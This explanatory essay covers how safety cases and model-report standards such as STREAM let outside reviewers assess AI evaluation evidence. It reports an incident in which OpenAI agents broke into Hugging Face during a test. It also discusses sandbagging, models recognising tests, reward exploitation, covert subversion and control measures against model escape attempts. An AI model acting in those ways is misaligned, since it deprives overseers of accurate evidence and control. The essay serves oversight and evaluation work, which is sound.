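# How safety cases and evaluation reports let outside reviewers judge AI safety evidence

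## What outside reviewers are given and what they have to take on trust

Companies that build AI models test them for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, then pass the results to outside reviewers, who judge the evidence without having produced it. These reviewers may be regulators, government institutes, auditors or independent evaluators. Some have only what the developer gives them, while others can also run their own tests. SecureBio, an independent evaluation organisation, has assessed several models for biosecurity risks before their release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

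Outside reviewers receive the evidence mainly in two kinds of document. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. A model report, which developers also call a system card or model card, gives a model's test results and the developer's conclusions about risk. The developer publishes or files it alongside the model.

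### Who writes the documents, and where they come from

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes a safety case before a major decision, typically whether to release a system. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the people who decide, such as the company's board or a regulator. They treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

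A safety case has four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define what counts as safe enough. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The arguments connect the evidence to that objective. They use an inability argument, which is that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. The evidence consists of test reports, expert consultations and forecasts. The scope specifies which model and safeguards the case covers, who has access to the model, and how long the case applies. The developer in the sketch leaves a margin for a year of improvements to prompting and to the software around the model, and for some further training. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

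Readers may use a model report to make different decisions, such as whether to buy the model, regulate it or test it further. The developer may also act on the same results. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), developers use biology tests when deciding whether to strengthen safeguards, restrict access, increase monitoring or change their deployment plans.

The safety case comes from British regulation of dangerous industries. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces it from nuclear power, where a licence under a 1965 Act obliges the operator to produce an adequate case, to chemical plants and then to offshore oil, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988. From the end of November 1995, no operator could lawfully run an installation on the UK continental shelf until the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its case (HSE, *An interim evaluation of the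 Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995). Cullen, the judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, reasoned in *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996) that major accidents often arise when several factors coincide, so they are unlikely to recur in exactly the same way, and a rule based on the last accident may not prevent the next. The operator must therefore look for its own hazards, and it can be prosecuted if it departs from the procedures in its case.

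*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany each trained model. It would state the intended uses, the test data and the results, broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. The two worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments, and the template suits models of that sort. As *EvalCards* (2025) points out, it predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety tests and risk assessments, which now matter most to an outside reviewer.

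### From test items to a decision

A reviewer who wants to know whether a test result justifies a release has to follow four steps.

An evaluation starts by testing the model on a set of questions or tasks. A person, a program or another model grades the answers, and a rule turns the grades into a score. Evaluators have to choose that rule, since an average over all attempts and the best of several attempts measure different things.

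Next, someone interprets the score as a measure of a capability or a tendency. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has published guidance for third-party evaluators called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance uses the term "measurement construct" for what a test should measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. It advises evaluators to define the construct precisely beforehand, because the definition limits what anyone can later claim from the results.

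Inferring risk from capability requires evidence from outside the test. In August 2026, NTI and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI launched a group for people who test the biological capabilities of AI. In its founding document, NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, the group asks for a threat model, meaning an account of who would do the harm, in what setting and by what route. It also asks for evidence that the measured capability would remove or weaken an obstacle on that route, or make the harm worse. A higher score on a test of biological knowledge is little evidence of higher risk if the would-be attacker still lacks materials, laboratory space and practical skill. The evidence is stronger if the model can help a person troubleshoot an experiment they could not otherwise have completed.

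Reviewers can agree about the evidence and still disagree about the final decision. NTI plans an exercise in which participants apply one finding to decisions about safeguards and release, to see whether they disagree about the evidence, the threat model or how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

Different studies support different claims in a safety case. A capability test estimates what a model or system can do. A safeguard test shows how well particular controls block harmful help, but not what the model could do without them, so a good result does not prove that the model is harmless. An uplift study compares people who have access to the AI with people who do not, and its result depends on who took part and what other resources they could use. In an inability argument, which claims that a model lacks a capability, a low score is useful evidence only if the test was sensitive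 to that capability and the testers made a serious effort to draw it out, called elicitation. Without that effort, a low score may reflect a poor test.

### What a result depends on

According to NTI's group, a result describes how one system configuration performed when evaluators followed one procedure. The configuration is the model version together with its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to it), inference settings, tools, harness and safeguards. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The procedure covers the tasks, the evaluator's access to the system, the resources for elicitation, the scoring and the baseline for comparison. A change in any of these can change the score, even when the model is the same. The group gives the example of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works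 through a problem before it answers. The "high" and "max" settings can give different scores, and evaluators do not always report which they used.

The conditions of validity of a result are the facts about the model, the test and the intended use that must hold if the result is to support the claim that someone draws from it. An invented example shows how many there are. Suppose a model report contains the sentence "the model scored 40% on the virology test". Before using it, a reader would have to know:

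- Which version took the test, and whether customers will get the same one. The company that hosts the model matters too, since two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.
- Whether the safeguards were on. If the model refused half the questions and the grader counted refusals as wrong, then 40% overall means 80% on the questions it answered.
- The answer format. With four options per question, a model that knows the answer to one question in five and guesses the rest will score 40% on average. With open answers, guessing would earn it almost nothing.
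- How many attempts it had. If the testers gave credit for any success in five tries, 40% could go with a success rate of only about 10% per try. If 40% is the single-try rate, five tries would bring it to about 92%. (Both figures assume equally hard questions and independent tries.)
- Whether it had tools such as web search, what harness it ran in, and at what reasoning effort.
- The number of questions. With 50, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 54%. With 500, the interval narrows to about 36% to 44%.
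- What people score. If specialists average 25% on the same questions, 40% is alarming; if they average 90%, much less so.
- Whether the questions, or close copies, were in the training data.

A developer could put most of this information in a short table. With all of it, reviewers can tell whether two results differ because the testers used different systems or different procedures. NTI's group warns that reviewers still cannot conclude from it that two tests measure the same thing.

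### Kinds of validity

That last problem has a vocabulary of its own. In a proposal for a European body to set standards for AI tests, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, named four aims: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.)

A result is internally valid if it is true of the test itself and does not come from a fault in the method. If the virology score changes when the testers reword the questions, it reflects the wording more than the model. Paskov and colleagues cite a case in which ten runs of one science test gave noisy results even though the phrasing and structure stayed the same.

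External validity, or transfer, is the degree to which a result holds in real use. In their example, Meta tested whether Llama 3 would comply with requests for harmful content, but did not account for users who cheaply remove the safeguards by fine-tuning (further training) the model. The finding may have been accurate for the model Meta tested, but it was a poor guide to the risk once users could modify the model.

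Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Paskov and colleagues treat it as part of external validity, while the International Network treats the two as related but distinct. Separating them is useful because the remedies differ. If a developer presents a virology test as measuring laboratory troubleshooting, but it measures recall of textbook facts, the developer needs another test. If the test does measure troubleshooting, but only on neatly written problems, it is uncertain whether the model could troubleshoot from a novice's muddled account of a failed experiment.

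A result is reproducible if the same data, code and conditions yield a consistent result again. A test is portable if other institutions can run it on their own equipment without rebuilding it, which lets them check a developer's claim. Neither property makes a test valid, because a badly designed test can give the same misleading result in every laboratory.

In 2024 Paskov and colleagues found no standards for any of this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models now calls for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but practice lags behind. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the American standards agency NIST opened for comment until the end of March 2026, still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

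### What remains on trust

Even if the developer reports every setting, the reviewer has to trust that the test ran as described. The International Network lists faults that an average score can hide: a model finds a solution file left in the test environment, a server runs a degraded copy of the model, or a subtle refusal is counted as a failure. Evaluators find these faults by reading the logs, the full record of what the model received and produced, and the Network advises them to keep those logs. A reviewer who gets only the score has to trust that someone read them.

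Wilkinson reports that when inspectors compared offshore and chemical installations with their safety cases, they found well-run sites with poor cases and poor sites with flattering ones. Those inspectors could at least visit the sites to check. A related worry is that operators come to write their cases for the inspector. When Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) replaced its guidance, it said in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that it wanted cases that operators use, rather than documents they produce mainly to satisfy the regulatory process. The new guide, *Safety cases*, treats the operator as the owner and main user of the case, though the case must also allow for independent review.

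There are four views on what an outside reviewer of AI needs. Advocates of safety cases want the developer to write out the whole argument and its assumptions, sometimes as a diagram in a formal notation, so that a reviewer can challenge each step. Advocates of standard reporting want to start with a fixed set of facts about every test, as in the STREAM criteria for chemical and biological tests, because a reviewer cannot assess an argument whose evidence is unclear. Others hold that reviewers need access to the model, the logs and the people who ran the tests, because no document is enough on its own, however good it is. Sceptics think that a claim of safety needs a kind of evidence that neither safety cases nor model reports now supply.

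## The case for safety cases: state the argument and its assumptions

Reviewers can challenge an assumption only if the developer has written it down and tied it to the claim that depends on it, which is the main reason for wanting a safety case. Suppose a developer reports that a new model failed every task in a hacking test, and concludes that the model is safe to release. A reviewer might suspect that the testers gave up too soon, or that customers will connect the model to software it lacked in the test. The report does not show which of these suspicions would overturn the conclusion if they were right, and the developer can answer each one by pointing to other evidence.

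In a safety case the developer commits in advance to a chain of claims, so a reviewer who refutes one can see which others depend on it. Specialists can divide the work, with a virologist checking one part of the argument and a statistician another. Writing the case also helps the developer, because it may reveal that a step everyone thought obvious has no evidence. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and his colleagues value even unfinished cases because the gaps show what research is missing. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) cite one such open question from the institute's researchers about how far current training methods encourage models to deceive.

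### Goal Structuring Notation

Tim Kelly and others at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s because long safety cases in prose were hard to follow and even harder to check. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

A GSN diagram is a tree with the most general claim at the top. The author builds it in roughly this order:

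1. State a goal, which is a claim that can be true or false, such as "this chat model cannot write working attack code for known software flaws".
2. Attach the context that fixes what the goal means: which version of the model, which users, and what counts as working.
3. Choose a strategy for breaking the goal into smaller ones, for example by type of software.
4. Attach assumptions and justifications. An assumption is a statement that the author takes as true without supporting it in the diagram, such as "users cannot retrain the model". A justification explains why the author's approach is acceptable, for instance why these types of software cover the ones that attackers target.
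5. Write the smaller goals, and repeat the process until each is narrow enough for evidence to settle it.
6. Attach a solution to each of the narrowest goals. "Solution" is GSN's word for a reference to evidence, such as a test report.

The diagram uses one kind of arrow to link a goal to whatever supports it and another to point to the context, assumptions and justifications, so that readers can distinguish these from the argument itself. A small diamond under a goal shows reviewers that the author has not supported it yet.

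Safety cases are useful to reviewers in large part because they distinguish goals from assumptions. If a reviewer doubts the assumption that "users cannot retrain the model", they can ask the developer to turn it into a goal and find evidence for it. A prose report might never state that assumption, because its writers took it for granted.

### Claims, arguments and side warrants

Claims Argument Evidence (CAE) comes from Adelard, a London safety consultancy co-founded by Robin Bloomfield. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines its parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that connects evidence, or a set of smaller claims, to the claim they support.

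Smaller claims can all be true without proving the larger one. "The model cannot attack the firm's web server" and "the model cannot attack the firm's mail server" do not show that it cannot attack the firm, unless the firm runs nothing else that an attacker could reach. In CAE, that extra statement is called a side warrant. It needs support like any other claim, and a reviewer can challenge it separately.

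Bloomfield and his colleagues found that a few standard steps cover most arguments. An author can split a claim into parts (decomposition), replace a vague term with a measurable one (concretion), work out one value from others (calculation), accept evidence as establishing a claim (evidence incorporation), or carry a claim over from one object to another (substitution). Arguments about AI rely heavily on substitution. Developers test one configuration and release another, or test on practice networks and draw conclusions about real ones. In each case, the side warrant is that the two configurations or networks are alike in every respect that matters to the claim.

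Feakins and colleagues object that a published template for a cyber safety case leaves out the argument at a crucial point. The template rests the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence. This omission matters to a reviewer because test results show only that a model failed certain tasks. Concluding that there is "no risk" requires further premises about how hard the testers tried and how well the tasks represent real attacks, and the author would have to state those premises in an argument node.

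### Defeaters and residual doubt

A complete diagram can still be unconvincing. In 2020 Bloomfield and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, proposed a stricter version of CAE called Assurance 2.0, which also covers how confident to be in the top claim.

They want each step of the argument to be deductive wherever possible, so that if the smaller claims and the side warrant are true, the claim above must be true. An author who writes "these results suggest that the model is safe" expresses doubt without saying what is in doubt. Under this rule, the author must say which claim, warrant or piece of evidence the doubt is about.

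Evidence also has to distinguish the claim from its opposite. The usual measure is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a model fails all 60 tasks in a hacking test. That result is almost certain if the model lacks the ability, but suppose it also has a 20% chance of occurring if the model has the ability and the testers fail to draw it out. The ratio is then about 1 divided by 0.2, or 5. A reviewer who began with even odds would end at 5 to 1, or about 83% confidence that the model lacks the ability.

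Running 6,000 tasks by the same method would hardly help, since poor elicitation would make the model fail those as well. It would help more to bring in a second team with more time and better methods. If their failure cut the chance of a missed ability to 2%, the ratio would rise to 50 and the reviewer's confidence to 98%. (All these figures are invented.)

Bloomfield and Rushby then ask authors and reviewers to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. The search is partly a guard against confirmation bias. Each defeater gets its own entry in the case, and the developer may answer it with new evidence, narrow the claim until the defeater no longer applies, or concede it. Later reviewers can see which doubts others have raised and judge the answers. The search should continue until those involved are confident that no credible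 new information would change the decision. This standard is very demanding for AI because, as Lee and colleagues point out, developers discover what a model can do only after training it.

Some doubts will remain, and they add up. The probability that at least one claim is false can be as high as the sum of each claim's probability of being false. If a top claim needs three smaller claims and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the doubt about the top claim may be as much as 15%, before counting any doubt about the side warrant. Assurance 2.0 calls for a judgement on whether the consequences of these residual doubts are tolerable.

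This arithmetic limits what an inability argument can achieve. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the limit on the yearly probability of a catastrophe was one in ten million. If there is a 15% chance that the model has the dangerous capability, the developer must also show that a capable model would have less than about a seven in ten million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Hardly any capability test could support such a figure, so the developer would need other barriers or a less ambitious objective.

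### The kinds of argument and what they need

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four categories: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it from causing one, it is trustworthy although it could do harm, and (for much more powerful systems) credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

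An inability argument is the easiest to test, but it is also the first to stop holding. It needs a sensitive test, serious elicitation, and a threat model that covers every important route to the harm. The released system must be no stronger than the tested one, and users must not be able to add the missing ability by retraining the model or giving it better tools. The model must also not have deliberately underperformed in the test (sandbagging).

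Once a model has the dangerous ability, the developer can argue from safeguards instead. The requirements depend on whether people or the model itself might try to get around the safeguards. For human misuse, testers must attack the safeguards about as skilfully and persistently as real attackers would. The developer must also protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, because anyone who runs a stolen copy can leave the safeguards out. For the model itself, testers must simulate its attempts to escape control and show that monitors would catch them in time for someone to act. In either case, the safeguards must be running wherever the model is in use, including inside the company.

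In an argument from trustworthy behaviour, the developer accepts that the model could do harm and that the safeguards might fail, but claims that the model will not try to do harm. This is the hardest kind of argument to support with tests, since a model may behave well because it can tell that it is being tested, or because the test gave it no reason to misbehave.

A current project shows how such an argument can be broken into claims. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it describes as complementing its safety cases. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described the plans in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One assessor, Apollo Research, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests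 do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detectability, which is in effect its side warrant. If the company could not have detected an attempt, finding none in the records of internal use is weak evidence that there were none. If Apollo rejects the detectability claim, it should not count a clean record as evidence of good behaviour.

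If a safety case relied on AI advisers, someone would still have to show that the advisers judge accurately on questions humans cannot easily check, and that they do not tend to favour the system under review.

### An invented inability case

Suppose a developer wants to release a chat model, M, that can reply only in text. The top claim of its safety case is that M will not significantly help an attacker without specialist training break into company networks. The developer reasons that M could help in three ways: by advising the attacker, writing attack code, or carrying out the attack itself. The safety case has a sub-claim for each.

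| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Advice: M raises the share of novices who can produce a workable attack plan by less than ten percentage points | In a trial, 6 of 100 novices with M and web search produced a workable plan, against 5 of 100 with web search alone | The novices resemble likely attackers; users cannot retrain M |
| Code: M can write working attack code for fewer than one in ten known flaws | M failed on all 60 flaws in a test, with 20 tries at each | M cannot run code and see the result; the testers drew out its full ability; the 60 flaws are typical; users cannot retrain M |
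| Action: M has no means of acting on a network | An engineer inspected the system and confirmed that M can only send text to the user | The developer adds no tools after release; people use M only through its website, so they cannot easily connect it to tools of their own |

The results narrowly support the first two sub-claims. Allowing only for sampling error, the true effect of M's advice could be anywhere from a loss of five percentage points to a gain of seven. Even the largest gain is below the limit of ten points, but it would more than double the novices' success rate, so a reviewer might think the limit too generous. All 60 attempts failed, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%, within the limit of 10%.

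The side warrant is that M could help only through advice, code or action. A reviewer could raise the obvious defeater that M could write convincing emails that trick employees into giving up their passwords. All three sub-claims could then be true while the top claim is false. The developer would have to add a sub-claim about deception or limit the top claim to technical attacks.

Suppose the developer limits the claim. Three months later it gives M a terminal with an internet connection, so that M can run commands and read the output. The assumption that the developer adds no tools is now false, and so is the assumption that M cannot run code. The sub-claims are affected differently:

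- The action claim is false. M now has a means of acting on a network, whether or not it has the skill to use it.
- The code claim has lost its support. M did fail on all 60 flaws, but it was writing code without being able to try it out. With a terminal it can run the code, read the error message and correct the mistake. Nobody knows what it would score, so the substitution of the released model for the tested one no longer works.
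- The advice claim probably stands. People in both groups of the trial could already search the web, and what they produced was a plan. A cautious reviewer might still ask for a smaller repeat of the trial, since M can now check parts of a plan by trying them.

The top claim depended on all three, so it fails too. M may still be harmless in practice, but the developer no longer has an argument that it is. To make one, the developer could repeat the code test with the terminal and replace the action claim with a claim about skill, tested on practice networks. It could also switch to a safeguards argument by blocking the terminal's access to outside systems, but it would then need evidence that the block works.

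A thorough model report would also have recorded that M had no tools in the test, and an attentive reader could have spotted the change. The safety case adds the link from that fact to two sub-claims, so the developer knows what to retest and what it can leave alone. However, someone still has to compare the list of assumptions with the current system to notice when one fails. The method also does not help with assumptions that neither the developer nor the reviewer has thought of.

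### What AI should borrow from safety engineering

Advocates of safety cases disagree about what a good one for AI would contain. Feakins and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the name and the diagrams but left out most of the engineering.

Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of safety cases in AI. Much of the AI literature treats a safety case as a justification for release, written after the developer has trained the model and found nothing too alarming in tests. In other industries, work on the safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Aircraft engineers test propellers against bird strikes, but an engine is safe mainly because of decisions they made long before those tests. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to account for their decisions in the same way, including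 what they left out of the training data and whether they should have built a given type of model.

The method they recommend begins with hazards, meaning potential sources of harm. The developer lists them in a log, removes those it can, reduces the likelihood or severity of the rest, and names someone responsible for accepting what remains. In their example of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, developers cannot remove all the dangerous information from a model's enormous training text. Training with human feedback makes harmful answers less common, and deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers, reduces them further. The developer records each measure along with its known weaknesses.

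They also object to particular proposals by Clymer and colleagues. One is to turn successful arguments into fixed standards, which would lose the flexibility safety cases are meant to provide. Another is to have reviewers read a "risk case", the argument that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, and their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. That history does not settle the matter, because a reviewer could still learn something from the best argument that an AI system is dangerous, which is also the point of looking for defeaters.

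Feakins and colleagues go further and argue that without the techniques of safety engineering there would be no reason to use safety cases for AI, because researchers justify the method by its record in other industries. This is too strong. That record is one reason to use safety cases, but writing down assumptions where a critic can find them is useful regardless of how the method performed in other industries.

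Their treatment of extreme risks also has a problem. They note that if a model had even a tiny chance of destroying humanity, the severity of the harm would seem to be infinite. Their answer is the British rule that operators must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an operator stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But no precaution costs too much against an infinite harm, so the rule would never allow a release. Whoever applies it must first put a finite value on the catastrophe or set a separate limit on its probability.

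Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, think that the classical methods are not enough for AI, however diligently people apply them. Engineers who build a railway signalling system can specify what it should do and trace a failure to a component. AI developers train a model towards a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and then find out what it can do. They often have no agreed right answer to test against. A business that builds on another company's model may find that the model has changed without notice, so it cannot freeze the configuration it assessed.

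They find that AI safety cases lack a common set of parts. One team's "robustness claim" may mean something different from another's, which makes it hard for a reviewer to compare two cases. They classify the claims, arguments and evidence that AI safety cases use, and offer reusable patterns for common problems. When there is no reliable standard for judging a system, one pattern argues that the system is no worse than what it replaces. Their worked example is an AI system that helps a government assess tenders. It would be compared with existing methods, which may never have been formally assessed. An argument that the new system is "no worse than before" supports only a claim about added risk, so if the old process was poor, the new one may be poor as well.

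The two groups even judge the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues differently. Lee and colleagues credit it with putting capability tests at the centre of the argument, as an opaque technology requires, but find its range of claims and evidence too narrow. Feakins and colleagues use it as an example of poor construction.

An aircraft engineer can usually explain why a design decision prevents a failure. If AI developers could explain their training decisions as well, the York approach would give reviewers far better evidence than tests do, but developers can currently explain them only in part. The York example takes its evidence from published research on methods of reducing risk, so it shows what form the argument should have but could not show that any particular model is safe. A developer can still record its training decisions and the reasons for them, and a reviewer would learn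 more from that record than from a safety case begun on the day of release. But much of the case will still depend on tests of the finished model, and for those the developer needs the kind of patterns that Lee and colleagues propose.

### Who uses safety cases now

AISI made safety cases a research programme in 2024. Its researchers have since written a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities and a sketch of a safety case based on control measures. Both build on the categories of Clymer and colleagues. Feakins and colleagues also point to the safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though the Anthropic policy they cite is from 2024. Google DeepMind has published a safety case that outsiders have reviewed.

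OpenAI had a safety cases programme before it said much about it publicly. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Jasmine Wang co-led the programme after joining OpenAI in 2025 from AISI, where she had led a team. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which concerns reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries tasks and a grading system rewards success. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such training run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

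The proposal partly answers the complaint about timing, because it applies while the developer is still training the model. Under it, developers should check their training data and grading, and penalise models that exploit faults in a task to earn rewards. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and stop work if that rate passes a threshold. As The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what AI agents did, and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines did not cover using models inside the company or releasing them to customers.

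Some of the procedures thezvi lists in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* would give a reviewer material that safety cases often lack. They include written dissents in which staff imagine how a run might go wrong, a statement of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He thinks full adoption would greatly improve on current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

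Most of these guidelines describe controls and procedures. To turn them into a safety case, a developer would have to state the claim they support (for example, that no agent will reach an outside system during the run) and show how much each control contributes to it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. During research, the company relies mostly on sandboxes (closed computing environments) and monitoring, because it is not yet sure how the model will behave. Later it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the argument shifts from control towards trustworthiness as the model gains access to more of the world.

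OpenAI also said that the July incident, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, had shown why it should not rely on sandboxes alone. In a safety case for training, "the sandbox holds" must therefore be a claim with its own evidence. OpenAI collects some by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. That evidence applies to the next model only if the models that tested the sandbox were at least as good at escaping as the next model is.

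## The case for standard reporting of each test

Every branch of a safety case ends in a reference to evidence, usually a test report, but the report may tell a reviewer very little. In the invented case above, the developer wrote that M failed on all 60 flaws, with 20 tries at each. To check the assumption that the testers drew out M's full ability, a reviewer needs to know what prompts they used, how long they spent improving them and whether M refused any of the tasks. If the test report omits these facts, the reviewer can't get them from the safety case diagram. Advocates of standard reporting think that most failures of outside review begin with test results whose method nobody has described, and they propose a common checklist to fix this.

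*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. STREAM is short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Version 1, from August 2025, covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Several of its authors work for organisations that test models, including METR and SecureBio, and the team took comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

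They complain that model reports look like scientific papers but often omit basic facts about method, and they point to medicine, which had a similar problem. A doctor cannot judge a drug trial without knowing how the researchers assigned patients to the drug or the placebo, and how many dropped out. CONSORT, a guideline for reporting clinical trials, lists facts of this kind, and many medical journals require authors to report them. A badly run trial can still comply, but readers can then see what was wrong with it.

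McCaslin and colleagues also cite, as a warning, the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about the heart risks of Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. But CONSORT dates from 1996, before Vioxx went on sale, so the case also suggests that a reporting standard does little against a company determined to mislead. It helps more with developers who are honest but hurried, or who have never thought about what an outside reader would need to know.

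### The six categories of STREAM

STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories. Meeting the minimum requirement for a criterion earns half a point, and meeting the fuller requirement earns one point. The facts have to be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for facts that only the benchmark's designers have published.

**Threat relevance.** The developer states which capability the test measures and which threat it bears on, including the type of attacker and weapon. It gives an example question and answer. It also states which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability, and whether it set those thresholds before running the test. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether the score matters for safety. In a sample entry, novices score 60% on an easy multiple-choice test. A model that scores below that is very unlikely to have expert laboratory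 skill, while one that scores above it might and needs further testing.

**Test construction, grading and scoring.** These criteria cover the number of questions, the answer format, the origin of the answer key and the graders. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether a score reflects the model's answers or the way they were marked. For example, a key that accepts only one unit of measurement will reject correct answers given in another. AI graders can recognise answers from their own family of models and mark them more generously. A developer that uses an AI grader should therefore name it, describe its instructions, and report whether anyone checked its marks against those of human experts and how closely they agreed.

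**Model elicitation.** The developer should state which version it tested and whether customers will get the same one. If the report does not name the version, a reader cannot tell whether the result applies to the product. Companies often test an earlier snapshot, which may be weaker than the finished model. In that case the developer should estimate the difference.

The developer must also list the safeguards that were active and describe any attempt to get around them. Without this information, reviewers can't tell whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or refusals that a skilled attacker could get around, as in the virology example. Ideally the developer would test the model with and without safeguards and report both results, because safeguards don't always lower scores. On two chemical and biological tests, OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them. One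 possible reason is that the extra training used to stop a model refusing also damages its abilities.

The last elicitation criterion covers prompts, tools, the harness, the number of attempts, limits on time or text, and any fine-tuning. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Davidson and colleagues that a single technique, such as giving a model tools or having it reason step by step, could raise its benchmark score to rival a much larger model's. A reader told only that a test used "custom fine-tuning" cannot judge whether a determined attacker would get more out of the model than the testers did.

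**Model performance.** The developer reports summary figures, usually the average and the highest score, because a single dangerous answer may be enough to do harm. It also reports how results changed under other conditions. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a model averages 47% with the standard method, 53% with a better harness, and 64% when it also has more time and testers keep the best of five attempts. In another, human experts average 62%. A reader who saw only the 47% would place the model well below the experts, and one who saw only the 64% would place it about level with them. But the 64% may overstate what an attacker could achieve, because testers have a marking scheme for picking the best of five answers, and an attacker might not know which answer was best.

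The developer must also report a confidence interval or a similar measure of uncertainty, and the number of runs used to calculate it. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a gap between two models is more than noise. STREAM leaves the choice of measure to the evaluator, which is a weakness. An interval calculated from ten runs of the same questions covers only the variation between runs. It leaves out the sampling error from having few questions, which more runs do not reduce.

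**Baseline performance.** For these tests, the most useful comparison is usually with human experts. The developer reports who the experts were, how it recruited them, how they scored, how long they had, what they could look up and how they were rewarded for doing well. "Expert" might mean a virologist with 20 years in a laboratory or a graduate in a neighbouring field. Experts who are tired, rushed or badly paid will set a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

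A developer without human results has to explain why and offer another comparison. The easiest comparison is with the developer's previous model, but then each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last, even long after the models have become dangerous.

**Results interpretation.** The developer states its conclusion about risk, how much each test contributed to that conclusion, any notable disagreement among its staff, and how long staff had to consider the results before release. It also predicts how much the model's performance could improve with better prompting and tools over the next three to six months, or over one to two years if it will publish the weights, because it can't recall them afterward.

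This category also contains the falsification conditions, which are the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. In the sample entry, the company sends the British and American government institutes a list of five conditions before it runs the tests. If three hold, the model moves to a higher risk level. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks. Another is that it raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. If a report omits these conditions, a reader cannot tell whether any result would have stopped the release, or whether the company moved the threshold after seeing the scores.

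### How three model reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three graders had helped write the standard. For most tests, two of them graded each criterion separately and recorded their reasons, but only one did the first grading of the Gemini report because time was short. The three then met to settle their disagreements, by majority vote where necessary, and sent their grades to the companies' safety teams for comment.

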